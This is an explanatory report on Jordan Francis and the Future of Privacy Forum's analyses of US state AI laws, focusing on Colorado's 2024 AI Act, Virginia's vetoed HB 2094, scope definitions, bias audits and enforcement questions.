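# Jordan Francis's Analyses of US State AI Laws

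## Jordan Francis and the 2024 survey of state AI bills

Jordan Francis is Senior Policy Counsel at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit think tank in Washington, D.C., and has co-written several of its analyses of how US states regulate automated decisions about people. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on data privacy or artificial intelligence, so state legislatures have been writing their own rules for the software that employers, lenders, landlords and insurers use to score people. FPF staff follow the state bills, compare their wording and explain them to lawmakers and companies.

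Francis worked on privacy law before he turned to AI bills. He studied mathematics and economics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, earned a law degree from the University of Minnesota in 2022, and spent the next academic year as a research fellow at Washington University's Cordell Institute for Policy in Medicine & Law. According to the Cordell Institute's *Jordan Francis, JD*, his work there included comments to the Federal Trade Commission on commercial surveillance and a letter to a federal agency on AI accountability, both with the privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog. Consumer privacy legislation is still his main subject. The latest posts on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Jordan Francis* page cover biometric data, Delaware's privacy act and a Vermont law on the design of online services for children.

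### FPF, its funders and the lawmakers' working group

Private money pays for most of the Future of Privacy Forum's (FPF) work. Its 2024 slide deck, *Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation*, counts more than 220 member companies and five foundations among FPF's supporters. According to FPF's *Member Levels Benefits*, membership costs $15,000 for start-ups and non-profits and $100,000 or more for the top tier, whose members can consult FPF staff about their internal programs and get strategic guidance on policy. Members include Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional's *California Hold My Beer*. Some of the companies that state AI laws would regulate therefore help pay for FPF's analysis of those laws.

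FPF also convened many of the people writing the bills. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) announced that its Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group had more than 200 state lawmakers from over 45 states by October 2024. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, chaired the steering committee that chose the topics, and FPF helped to find speakers. The group alternated between open sessions with outside experts and closed sessions for lawmakers and their staff. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* page describes FPF as a neutral facilitator and says the group dealt with FPF's members only when the committee invited one to speak as an expert.

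Ball disputed the word "neutral". In his autumn 2024 essay on a draft Texas bill, he pointed out that four steering committee members had sponsored strikingly similar bills within a year, in Virginia, Colorado, Connecticut and Texas. He concluded that FPF was leading a multistate effort and that the core of the Texas draft had come from a well-funded policy organization. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Texas Plows Ahead*, he went further, calling FPF a progressive non-profit focused on importing European-style technology law.

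Jules Polonetsky, chief executive of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), responded on February 25, 2025, in a statement that FPF added to its announcement. He denied any wish to import European rules and said that over 90% of FPF's funding was private. He wrote that government grants had not paid for the working group and that FPF had played no role in the Texas bill, whose sponsor had worked with a conservative Texas think tank. He also withdrew FPF from the group to keep misperceptions about the group from damaging FPF's wider reputation as non-partisan.

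Six weeks later Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Polonetsky. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) released, Cruz questioned how far federal grants had influenced FPF's work in the states and accused FPF of retitling an old press release to hide its support for President Biden's AI order. The committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, called FPF "a key player" in the Texas bill, a role Polonetsky had denied.

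Neither critic produced a draft or message showing FPF staff writing that bill. Their evidence is mostly the overlap between the steering committee and the sponsors, which would look much the same if lawmakers had simply borrowed from one another. Lawmakers did plan to share bills. In December 2024, members of the group announced draft model bills for the coming year in an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*. But FPF did more than host the group. By their own account, its staff had engaged directly with policymakers on numerous proposals. The closed sessions ran under the Chatham House Rule, which bars participants from revealing who said what, so outsiders have little evidence for checking either version.

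### What the survey covered

That account of FPF's engagement comes from *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), a report that FPF published in September 2024. Keir Lamont was then director of FPF's US legislation team, Tatiana Rice was its deputy director, and Francis was a policy counsel on it. All three signed the whole report, so none of its findings can be attributed to Francis alone.

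They reviewed key bills from 2023 and 2024, drew on their talks with lawmakers, and took comments from outside readers. Two of the readers worked for Workday, which sells human-resources software. One each came from BSA, a software trade association; Consumer Reports; and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. The last was Maroney, a Connecticut legislator whose bill, SB 2, the report discusses.

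The survey examines a selection of state AI measures in detail. Rice's preview slides give a total of about 112 relevant bills in some 33 states, with 17 enacted, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *Report Supplement* (2024) lists the 17 bills, laws and draft rules that the report cites most. Rice and colleagues found that the most common framework governs AI in "consequential decisions", meaning decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to things such as jobs, housing, credit or health care. At least seven proposals in 2024 used the term "high-risk artificial intelligence system", and at least ten referred to automated decision tools or technology. Those figures are well short of a majority of the 112 bills, and the report doesn't tally bills by type, so it is safest to read the finding as meaning that this was the most common single framework, not that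 most bills used it.

A smaller set of bills targeted particular technologies. For generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, lawmakers mostly wanted disclosure. Utah's SB 149 requires businesses to make clear when a consumer is dealing with a machine, and a California bill would require developers to publish documentation about their training data. California's SB 1047 addressed frontier models, the largest general-purpose systems. It would have required developers to keep a written safety protocol and be able to shut a model down completely, and it used computing power as one test of which models to cover. Critics said computing power is a poor measure of risk. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

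The Future of Privacy Forum's (FPF) next annual survey, *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), does not name Francis as an author. In a preview of the survey, *2025 Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025), FPF staff reported that legislatures had moved towards targeted rules centered on transparency.

### Five questions of scope

Rice and colleagues use five questions to analyze the scope of a consequential-decision bill, and most of the field's terms come from the answers.

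The 2024 survey of state AI bills found near-consensus on the definition of artificial intelligence used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

The bills usually covered decisions in eight areas: education, employment, housing, financial services, essential government services, health care, insurance and legal services. Civil rights law already covers several of these. California's AB 2930, an influential bill, also covered utilities, criminal justice, adoption and voting. Some bills covered only decisions to provide or deny a service, while the Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205, signed on May 17, 2024 and here called the 2024 Act) also covered decisions about its cost and terms. Lawmakers had not agreed on whether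 to cover advertising, which can determine who hears about a job or an apartment.

How large a part must the AI play? This was the hardest question, and the next part of this section takes it up.

The rules apply to developers, who build or substantially modify AI systems, and to deployers, who use those systems to make decisions about people. The two roles are separated because they have different information. A developer knows the training data but seldom has access to a deployer's workplace, while the deployer sees the results but may know nothing about how the system produced them. One company can be both, and under the 2024 Act a deployer who substantially modifies a system takes on a developer's duties.

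Bills commonly exempted everyday tools such as calculators and spellcheckers, businesses that another law already governed, some small deployers, and certain activities in the public interest, such as product recalls. Opponents of the small-business exemption noted that civil rights laws have no such exemption.

Most of these bills address algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact on a protected group that results from the use of an AI system. The word "impact" matters because a tool can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. Under existing civil rights law, such a disparity prompts further scrutiny but is not automatically unlawful. Rice and colleagues thought it unclear how the new provisions would fit with that analysis. Legislators were divided over whether to ban algorithmic discrimination outright or impose a duty of care against it.

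### How large a part must the AI play?

Lawmakers had three main terms to choose from, and California's privacy regulator added a variant of the first.

| Term | Where it appeared | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating (lowest threshold) | First draft of California's privacy rules on automated decisions | The system helps a human to decide |
| Substantially facilitating | Revised California draft, July 2024 | The output is a key factor in the human's decision |
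| Substantial factor (middle) | Connecticut SB 2, then the 2024 Act | The output comes from an AI system, assists in the decision and is capable of altering the outcome |
| Controlling factor (highest) | California AB 331 (2023), Virginia HB 747 (2024) | Undefined |

A program might score 200 applicants for one job and give a recruiter a ranked list. The recruiter then reads the top twenty applications and invites five people to interview.

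If the law covers anything that facilitates a decision, it covers this program and may also cover the calendar software that books the five interviews. Company representatives complained to Rice and colleagues that such a broad term could cover scheduling tools, calculators and Excel spreadsheets, which have no significant effect on anyone by themselves. Lists of exempt technologies only partly address this complaint. Under the 2024 Act, as the text in the Future of Privacy Forum supplement shows, a listed tool loses its exemption once it becomes a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Ball objected to a similar clause in the Texas draft because a spreadsheet of job applicants might then count as regulated AI.

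The 2024 Act's definition of "substantial factor" covers the ranking but probably not the calendar. The ranking can alter the outcome because nobody reads the application in twenty-first place. The test is whether the output could alter the outcome, so a recruiter who read all 200 files and only consulted the ranks would probably still be using a covered system. That is less certain under California's revised wording, because it depends on whether the score was a key factor in the recruiter's thinking, which an outsider would struggle to prove.

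If "controlling factor" is undefined, a court would have to decide whether the recruiter or the ranking controlled the decision. The employer can argue that the recruiter did, because a person picked the five, while the applicant in 150th place can argue that the ranking did, because no person opened the file. Virginia's HB 747 tended to favor the employer because it covered only systems "specifically intended" to decide autonomously or to be a controlling factor, and it excluded systems meant for a preparatory task. A vendor who sells the ranking as an aid to recruiters could have relied on either clause.

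Civil rights and consumer groups feared this result, arguing that an organization could escape the law by having an employee rubber-stamp whatever the software proposed. The middle term was supposed to satisfy both camps, but according to Rice and colleagues, industry still found it unclear and civil society still found it weak. The hiring example supports industry's complaint more than civil society's. An employer can't use a rubber stamp to avoid a test based on what the output is capable of altering. But nearly any output that a human looks at before deciding is capable of altering something, and a company has no obvious way to tell in advance where the law stops applying.

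The survey illustrates the danger of evasion with New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023. The law requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for race and sex bias each year, publish the results and notify applicants. It applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

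Those numbers show how little the public could see, but not that some 370 employers broke the law. An employer with no covered tool has nothing to post, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. Some had concluded that theirs were not, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. Wright and colleagues therefore drew a lesson about how much discretion lawmakers should leave to regulated companies, which supports the civil society side of the argument. Weak enforcement is a competing explanation. The city acted on complaints and at first received none, and in December 2025 the state comptroller judged its enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The study cannot separate the effect of a loose definition from that of weak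 enforcement.

### Impact assessments and audits

For systems in scope, most of the bills require notices to the people affected, a risk management program and some examination of the system itself. Rice and colleagues distinguish two kinds of examination, impact assessments and audits. An impact assessment is a documented review of a system's purpose, risks, benefits and safeguards, and it should let the company decide whether and how to use the system. An audit tests the system against particular measures, such as accuracy or bias. They consider an audit alone usually insufficient for judging a system's risk.

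In New York City's bias audit, a single selection can change whether a tool looks suspect. The city's rules, which the Future of Privacy Forum supplement reproduces, require a selection rate for each group, meaning the share of its applicants who move forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose the 200 applicants were 100 men and 100 women, and the top twenty included 12 men and 8 women. The selection rates would be 12% and 8%, and the women's impact ratio would be 0.67. US employment regulators have long used a "four-fifths" rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so the tool would look suspect. If a woman replaced one of the men in the top twenty, the ratio would rise to 0.82, above the threshold. The city also requires ratios for combinations of sex and race, where the groups are even smaller.

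That arithmetic doesn't show why the gap exists, whether the program measures anything relevant to the job, or whether the recruiter ever looks below the twentieth name. An impact assessment can address all three questions, but its weakness is that the company usually assesses itself. Ball complained that under the Texas version, deployers would produce long reports and then ignore them.

Rice and colleagues doubted that audit methods were ready for lawmakers to rely on. Auditors had no standard procedure, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, was still developing techniques. Critics of the New York law said it required statistics that could be unreliable and could diverge from the four-fifths rule. Auditors would also need supervision, and the three authors urged lawmakers to build the capacity for it in government and industry.

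Other work on the New York law supports this doubt. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may omit some historical data, such as particular periods, if the published results disclose the choice. According to PYMNTS, many employers have no race or sex data for most of their applicants, and there is no mechanism for checking the figures they publish.

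## The July 2024 brief on the Colorado AI Act

Two months before the survey, the same three FPF authors published a policy brief on the 2024 Act, the first US law to regulate high-risk AI systems across the private sector. In *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) summarized each part of the law and followed each summary with their observations. All three signed the whole document, as they did with the survey.

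The Act never took effect. Colorado's legislature replaced it in May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). This section describes the version the governor signed on May 17, 2024, which required companies to comply from February 1, 2026. State senator Robert Rodriguez introduced the bill on April 10, and both chambers had approved the final text by May 8, four weeks later, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged a veto, complaining that legislators had rushed the bill without first identifying gaps in existing law.

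### A refused loan

Suppose a consumer finance company with 60 employees makes personal loans in Colorado. It buys a credit-scoring system from a software vendor and refuses a Colorado resident a loan because of a low score. Lending is one of the eight areas of consequential decisions, and the score is a substantial factor because the company uses it as a basis for its decision. The system is therefore high-risk, the vendor is its developer, and the lender is its deployer.

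The lender in this example is not a bank. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), banks and credit unions count as compliant if their regulators already examine their use of such systems under rules at least as strict. The brief describes this more loosely as an exemption for financial institutions.

The vendor must give the lender a statement of the system's foreseeable uses and known harmful uses, and documentation on the types of training data, the system's limitations, the testing before sale and the steps taken against bias. For example, the vendor might disclose that the training data included few people under 25 and that scores for that group are less reliable. The vendor must also supply, as far as feasible, whatever the lender needs for its impact assessment.

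The vendor must also alert the attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days if its own testing or a credible report from a deployer shows that the system has discriminated. Industry objected strongly to this duty. BSA (2024), the software trade association, asked a Senate committee to strike an earlier version of the clause, arguing that a developer may have no continuing relationship with its customers and that one customer's discriminatory use often has no bearing on another's. Rice and colleagues saw another difficulty in distinguishing bias against one person from an illegal pattern against a group. The legislature kept the clause, although Connecticut's SB 2, the model for the bill, no longer had one like it.

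The vendor can withhold trade secrets, an exception that Consumer Reports called overbroad. The exception also affects the lender's assessment, which only has to cover what the lender reasonably knows or can obtain. If the vendor withholds details of the training data, the lender can leave them out. A lender that withholds a trade secret from an applicant must tell the applicant so and give a basis for withholding it.

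The lender needs a risk management program that sets out who looks for discrimination, how they document it and how they reduce it. The program must be reasonable given the lender's size, the system's scope, the sensitivity of the data and recognized frameworks, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A lender with 60 employees could therefore run a less extensive program than a national lender.

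The lender must also complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and within 90 days of any deliberate change that creates a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. The assessment covers the system's purpose, risks, safeguards, inputs and outputs, any performance metrics, and how the system is monitored in use. Separately, the lender must check each year that the system is not causing discrimination.

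The lender doesn't file the assessment with the state, but the attorney general can demand it. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer who appeared with Rodriguez in the Regulatory Oversight Podcast's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026), recalled a proposal to require companies to file every assessment. The proposal failed over doubts that the state could store them all or pay anyone to read them. He also said that companies write two assessments, one for outsiders and one under attorney-client privilege. The attorney general may therefore be unable to get the franker one.

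Before deciding on the loan, the lender must tell the applicant in plain language that it uses the system, what the system is for and how it works. After refusing the loan, it must give her the principal reasons, including how far and in what way the system contributed, what type of data it processed and where the data came from. Some of this overlaps with federal law, which, as Rice and colleagues noted in the survey, already requires a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report to notify that person and identify the reporting agency.

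If the statement gives somebody else's missed payment as the reason, the applicant can have the record corrected and can appeal. A person must review the appeal if that is technically feasible. Rice and colleagues treat the consumer's "best interest" as a second exception to human review, but the enacted wording attaches that exception to the appeal itself. A deployer could therefore apparently refuse to hear any appeal when an appeal would not be in the consumer's best interest, for instance where delay would endanger the consumer's life. Neither exception fits a personal loan, since a loan officer can reread the file. The authors thought such appeals could become standard and pointed to a similar right in Minnesota's new privacy law.

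These rights work best against factual mistakes. If the missed payment was real and the applicant's complaint is that the system gives lower scores to people like her, she has no false data to correct, and she can't detect a pattern across thousands of decisions from the reasons for one refusal. Finding that pattern depends on the lender's own annual check.

### The same lender with 40 employees

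With 40 employees, the lender could drop the risk management program, the impact assessment and the public statement about its systems that it would otherwise post on its website. The brief gives two conditions for this exemption. The enacted text has five, and all of them must hold for as long as the lender uses the system:

- The lender has fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees.
- It does not use its own data to train the system.
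- It uses the system for the purposes that the developer disclosed.
- The system continues to learn from data other than the lender's own.
- The lender gives consumers access to any impact assessment that the developer completed and passed on, if it is similar to the one the lender would have had to write.

A lender that retrained the system on its own repayment records would lose the exemption, as would one that ignored the vendor's instructions and used credit scores to screen job applicants. Read literally, the fourth condition excludes a system that has stopped learning altogether, which is hard to reconcile with an exemption for simple off-the-shelf products. The fifth condition may require nothing, because the Act obliges the developer to supply information for an assessment but not to write one.

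The smaller lender must still give applicants notice, reasons, a chance to correct their data and an appeal, and must report any discrimination it discovers to the attorney general within 90 days. But the annual check for discrimination is in the same subsection as the impact assessment, so the lender is exempt from both. The brief doesn't mention that the exemption covers the annual check. The lender therefore has no specific duty to look for the discrimination it must report. It still has a general duty of care, and the attorney general could argue that a careful lender would have looked.

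Rice and colleagues report Connecticut senator James Maroney's argument for the exemption, which is that small firms have few resources and often buy off-the-shelf tools. They also note that the Federal Trade Commission took a different approach when it acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using off-the-shelf AI without adequate testing. The number of employees is a poor guide to the number of people affected. An online lender with 20 employees might score 50,000 applicants a year and still qualify for Colorado's exemption. California's AB 2930 would have excused a deployer from impact assessments only if it had fewer than 25 employees and its tools affected fewer than 1,000 people a year, so it would not have excused this lender.

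### A duty of care instead of a ban

The brief's most important legal judgment is that the Act probably does not impose strict liability, which would make a company liable for a harmful result however careful it was. The lender must use "reasonable care" against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and a court would probably consider the circumstances and industry standards when deciding whether it had. The Act's wording supports this reading well, since a ban on discriminatory results would not need words like "reasonable" and "foreseeable".

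Rice and colleagues contrast this duty with the prohibition in California's AB 2930, but their survey two months later describes a change to that prohibition. Earlier versions of the bill broadly banned deployers from using tools that resulted in algorithmic discrimination. By the time of the survey, the bill instead barred a company from using or supplying a tool if an impact assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination. A lender whose assessment found such a risk would have had to stop using the system, which would have given companies a reason not to find risks. In Colorado, the lender could have kept using the system and taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk.

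The brief describes both duties of care as covering risks from the system's "intended and contracted uses", but in the enacted text those words limit only the developer's duty, so the deployer's duty was broader than the brief suggests. If the lender broke its contract by using credit scores to choose tenants for a building it owned, its own duty would still apply, but the vendor's probably would not.

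Industry generally preferred a duty of care, but civil society groups wanted more. In testimony to the same committee as BSA, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) warned that "reasonable care" could hold discrimination by algorithms to a different standard than discrimination by people. A December 2024 coalition letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024) called for a ban on selling or using discriminatory systems. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group, argued that it would be better to strengthen civil rights law in general, because a law about AI ignores discrimination offline.

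CDT's worry is fair, but the Act partly addresses it by leaving every existing legal claim in place. An applicant who could sue the lender under civil rights law before the Act could still do so under the old standard.

### Discrimination without intent

A lender's scoring system might give weight to how long people have lived at their current address. If members of one ethnic group move more often, they will get lower scores, even though nobody at the lender means to disadvantage them. Lawyers use the term disparate impact for a neutral practice that burdens one protected group more than another. Rice and colleagues concluded that the Act appears to cover disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination, because it defines algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful differential "treatment or impact".

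Governor Jared Polis read the bill the same way, and Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024) reports that he signed it with reservations. In his signing statement he wrote that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, while this one departed from that practice by "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He asked legislators to reexamine this approach before the Act took effect.

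The Reason Foundation's *Colorado's attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won't protect consumers* went further, arguing that statistical patterns alone would now be enough to count as discrimination under the law. That overstates the Act, because its definition covers only an *unlawful* impact, and a statistical gap alone does not make a practice unlawful. The lender would also have breached its duty only if it failed to take reasonable care. Polis's generalization is too broad as well, since federal employment regulators had issued guidance in 2023 on measuring the adverse impact of hiring software.

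The word "unlawful" leaves the Act's reach uncertain. Rice and colleagues suggest that the sponsor may have meant only to confirm that existing civil rights law applies to AI. If so, the Act has no test of its own, and whether the address rule is algorithmic discrimination depends on what other laws prohibit in lending. Federal regulators, data scientists and civil rights advocates had argued that any rule against AI discrimination needs to cover disparate impact, because biased results can usually occur without a biased programmer.

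### Who decides how to test

The Act does not tell the lender how to test for bias. Rice and colleagues consider this an advantage over New York City's hiring law, which prescribes an audit. A company can choose its own measures as long as it conducts and documents the assessments. Civil society advocates replied that this gives companies too much leeway to declare their own systems non-discriminatory.

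The Act's text gives the critics some support. An impact assessment must list "any metrics" used to evaluate the system's performance and known limitations, so a lender that used no metrics could read this as requiring nothing. The annual check is harder to satisfy without metrics, since a lender can hardly know that its system isn't discriminating unless it compares results between groups. But the Act doesn't specify which groups to compare or how large a gap matters. In its letter, the coalition asked for mandatory tests of a system's validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure) and of its risk of violating civil rights and other laws. Lawmakers could have required such tests without choosing a single statistic for every industry.

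The attorney general could have filled in some of the detail, because the Act allowed him to write rules on impact assessments and approve risk management frameworks. Rice and colleagues therefore thought he might come to play a leading national role in setting AI governance standards. But the Act already recognized NIST's framework and an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which counted against that prediction because his approval would mostly have added alternatives to standards that others had written.

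Attorney General Phil Weiser also had little enthusiasm for the role. The brief had identified a real power but had not addressed whether he wanted to use it. In *Developing a True North for Regulating AI*, a conference speech that September, Weiser (2024) said Colorado faced "risks—and even perils" if it acted alone. He questioned whether disclosure duties were better than after-the-fact review, and warned that broad duties on deployers could reach almost every organization as AI spread into ordinary software. The following May, in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) called the Act a "problematic law" and asked for a one-year delay.

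### Presumption, cure and enforcement

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so the refused applicant can't sue the lender for breaking it. BSA, a software trade group, praised this choice, while EFF, a digital rights group, wanted it reversed. *Colorado Enacts Expansive AI Consumer Protection Bill, But More Work Is Needed*, from SIIA, another software trade group, raises the concern that the state might lack the capacity for the oversight the law required.

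Two provisions would have helped the lender if the attorney general did sue. Under the first, a rebuttable presumption, the court would assume that the lender had used reasonable care if it had met its duties as a deployer and followed any rules from the attorney general. The attorney general could still overcome the presumption, perhaps with emails showing that managers knew about a gap between groups and ignored it. CDT objected that companies would earn this protection by adopting "some limited safeguards". The objection is strongest for the lender with 40 employees, which would apparently qualify without a risk program, an assessment or an annual check, because those duties no longer applied to it.

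The second is an affirmative defense. The lender would have to prove that it discovered and cured the violation through feedback it encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the system fail) or an internal review, and that it otherwise complies with a recognized risk management framework. The brief lists NIST's framework as sufficient, but the enacted clause pairs it with ISO/IEC 42001. A lender that followed only NIST's framework would have to show that it qualified under another of the clause's options, such as a framework the attorney general had designated.

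The survey and the brief describe the cure differently. In September, Rice and colleagues wrote that under the Connecticut and Colorado frameworks a developer had to cure the violation within 30 days and provide notice and evidence. The official text from the Colorado General Assembly (2024) has no 30-day limit and no separate notice requirement for the defense, and it protects deployers as well as developers, so the July brief is the better guide. Rice and colleagues may have carried Connecticut's terms over to Colorado because the survey describes the two states together.

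The Act also leaves "cure" undefined. If the lender fixed the scoring system in June, the Act does not make clear whether the lender would also have to reconsider the people it had wrongly refused in May. Rodriguez said on the Regulatory Oversight Podcast that the Act was generally lenient because he expected new systems to make errors, did not want to stifle innovation, and was "really asking them to try". He hoped more liability would come later.

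Rice and colleagues ended with three questions about enforcement. One was whether the attorney general could bring two claims for the same discrimination, one under the Act and one under civil rights law. The Act preserves other claims but has no rule against duplicate penalties, so the text doesn't settle the question.

They also asked whether an individual could use information disclosed under the Act to bring a civil rights claim. The Act does not forbid the refused applicant from showing a court her statement of reasons. But it provides no basis for a private suit over violations of "this part 17 or any other law", and a lender could cite those words against a claim based on a breach of the Act.

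Their last question was whether a company sued under civil rights law could use its compliance with the Act as a defense. The Act's text goes further than the brief suggests, because it limits the presumption and the affirmative defense to actions by the attorney general. A lender might still offer its assessments as evidence of good practice, and a judge would have to decide how much weight to give them. The authors expected many of these questions to end in litigation unless legislators or the attorney general answered them first.

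## What happened to the model in Virginia and Colorado

Virginia came closest to following Colorado. In February 2025 its legislature passed a narrower version of Colorado's 2024 Act, but the governor vetoed it. Colorado then delayed its own law, and in May 2026 replaced it with one that relies mainly on notices and appeals. Tatiana Rice, Justine Gluck and Beth Do wrote FPF's main analyses of these events. Francis is not credited on any of them and has made no known comment on Virginia's bill.

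### Virginia's narrower test

Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado's bill, HB 2094, kept the main duties of Colorado's Act, including the duties to use reasonable care, carry out impact assessments, explain adverse decisions, and allow appeals.

The Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025) covered fewer systems than Colorado's law. Colorado's "substantial factor" test covered any AI output that assisted in a decision and could alter it. Virginia's bill also required the output to be the "principal basis" for the decision, meaning that it was used without human review, oversight, involvement or intervention, or without meaningful consideration by a human.

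Colorado's test covered the ranking used by the recruiter who reads only the top twenty of 200 applications. In Virginia, the employer could have argued that a person reviewed the list and considered twenty of the files. The applicant in 150th place could have replied that nobody considered hers. Virginia's definition leaves open whether the human has to consider the ranking or the applicant, so a court would have had to decide.

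Virginia's wording did address civil society groups' fear of rubber-stamping, because an employee who approved every recommendation without thinking would not have given it meaningful consideration. But this would have been hard to prove, because Virginia's attorney general would have needed evidence of how the employee reached each decision. Colorado's attorney general only needed to show what the output could change.

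HB 2094 also applied only to systems "specifically intended" to make consequential decisions autonomously or to be a substantial factor in them. This test concerned the system's purpose, so a company could still have breached its duty without meaning to discriminate. The wording left room for dispute over improvised uses. If an employer pasted résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asked whom to reject, the employer could argue that nobody had designed the chatbot for hiring, and the attorney general could argue that the employer's own intention was enough.

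The Virginia bill excluded systems intended for a preparatory task. In *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, the Washington think tank CSIS found that this and three other general exclusions matched those in the European Union's AI Act, and that Colorado had adopted only two of the four.

The bill's treatment of employment was confusing. It listed "access to employment" among its consequential decisions, but its definition of a consumer excluded anyone acting in a commercial or employment context. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reconciled the two by reading job applicants as private individuals, whom the bill would protect, and existing employees as people in an employment context, whom it might not. On that reading, the bill covered software that screens applicants but probably not software that scores the productivity of current staff.

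Virginia's bill had other limits that attracted less attention. It covered the provision or denial of a service but not its cost or terms, so a lender that approved a loan at a very high interest rate would not have made a consequential decision. It left out government services such as Medicaid. It added parole and probation, but its definition of a deployer excluded government bodies, which decide on parole.

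*Victory in Virginia* (2025), published by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported the bill, quotes Rice's reading of it. Rice called the framework "notably narrower in scope while maintaining key structural similarities" to Colorado's, and said that companies would not have to report to the attorney general or make public disclosures. The bill's text supports the first point well. The second may be slightly too strong, since according to Ogletree Deakins, deployers would have to make available a summary of how they manage the risk of discrimination.

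### The veto

Andrews reports in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* that the bill passed the Senate 21 to 19 and the House 51 to 47. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24, 2025. Based on those votes, supporters did not have the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override the veto.

Youngkin's explanation appears in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025). He argued that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and libel already protected consumers, that a "rigid framework" could not keep up with a fast-moving industry, and that the burden would be heaviest for small firms and start-ups without large legal departments. He also predicted a loss of jobs and investment.

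Business groups had made much the same case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked for a veto because nobody had properly studied the bill's effect on smaller businesses or its fit with existing Virginia law. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought only the largest technology companies could afford to comply. But Andrews reports that representatives of Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told a committee they supported the amended bill.

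The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, opposed HB 2094 for the opposite reason. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) called the bill "almost meaningless in practice" because of its exemptions. CSIS singled out the exemption for internal operations "reasonably aligned with the expectations of the consumer". A loan applicant surely expects the bank to score her, so a bank could have tried to use this exemption to avoid the law in an ordinary lending case.

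Both complaints could be right, though they sound contradictory. A start-up would have had to pay a lawyer to work out whether the principal-basis test applied to its product, while a large company could have added a human reviewer and treated itself as exempt. Even so, the small-business argument is a weak reason for rejecting the whole bill. Andrews points out in *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* that Youngkin could have returned it with amendments. Lighter duties for small firms would have dealt with that problem. Youngkin's other objections were to regulating AI in this way at all.

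R Street also said that the bill built on Europe's failed model of regulation, a charge similar to Dean Ball's against FPF over Texas. CSIS compared the bill with Europe's AI Act and found that it borrowed definitions, exclusions and labeling rules but imposed much lighter obligations. The AI Act sets technical requirements for each high-risk product, whereas Virginia's bill would have regulated only the conduct of developers and deployers. The bill would also have put more of the burden on deployers, such as schools and small companies, than on the firms that build the systems.

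Maldonado later planned to bring back a version limited to health care, according to Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmaker Reveals Plan to Regulate AI in Healthcare*.

### FPF's count of the 2025 session

The retreat to a single sector fits what FPF found across the country. For *The State of State AI*, Gluck and colleagues tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private-sector AI, directly or indirectly. They left out bills that mention AI only in passing, change criminal law, or cover subjects such as elections and public education, but included bills on government AI that would probably impose requirements on vendors. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which counts more broadly, listed 1,033 AI bills.

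Gluck and colleagues report that states enacted 20 of the 210 bills, or around 9%. They counted a bill as enacted once both chambers had passed it, even if the governor had not yet acted. Their supplement lists 11 signed bills and nine still awaiting a decision, eight from California and one from New York.

The report also describes the 20 bills in two incompatible ways. Its introduction puts most of the enacted bills under government use and state investment, but an endnote excludes bills solely about government use from the total. The list of bills matches the endnote. The 9% figure therefore divides a count of industry bills by a pool that includes government bills. About 160 of the tracked bills put obligations on industry, and 20 out of 160 is 12.5%.

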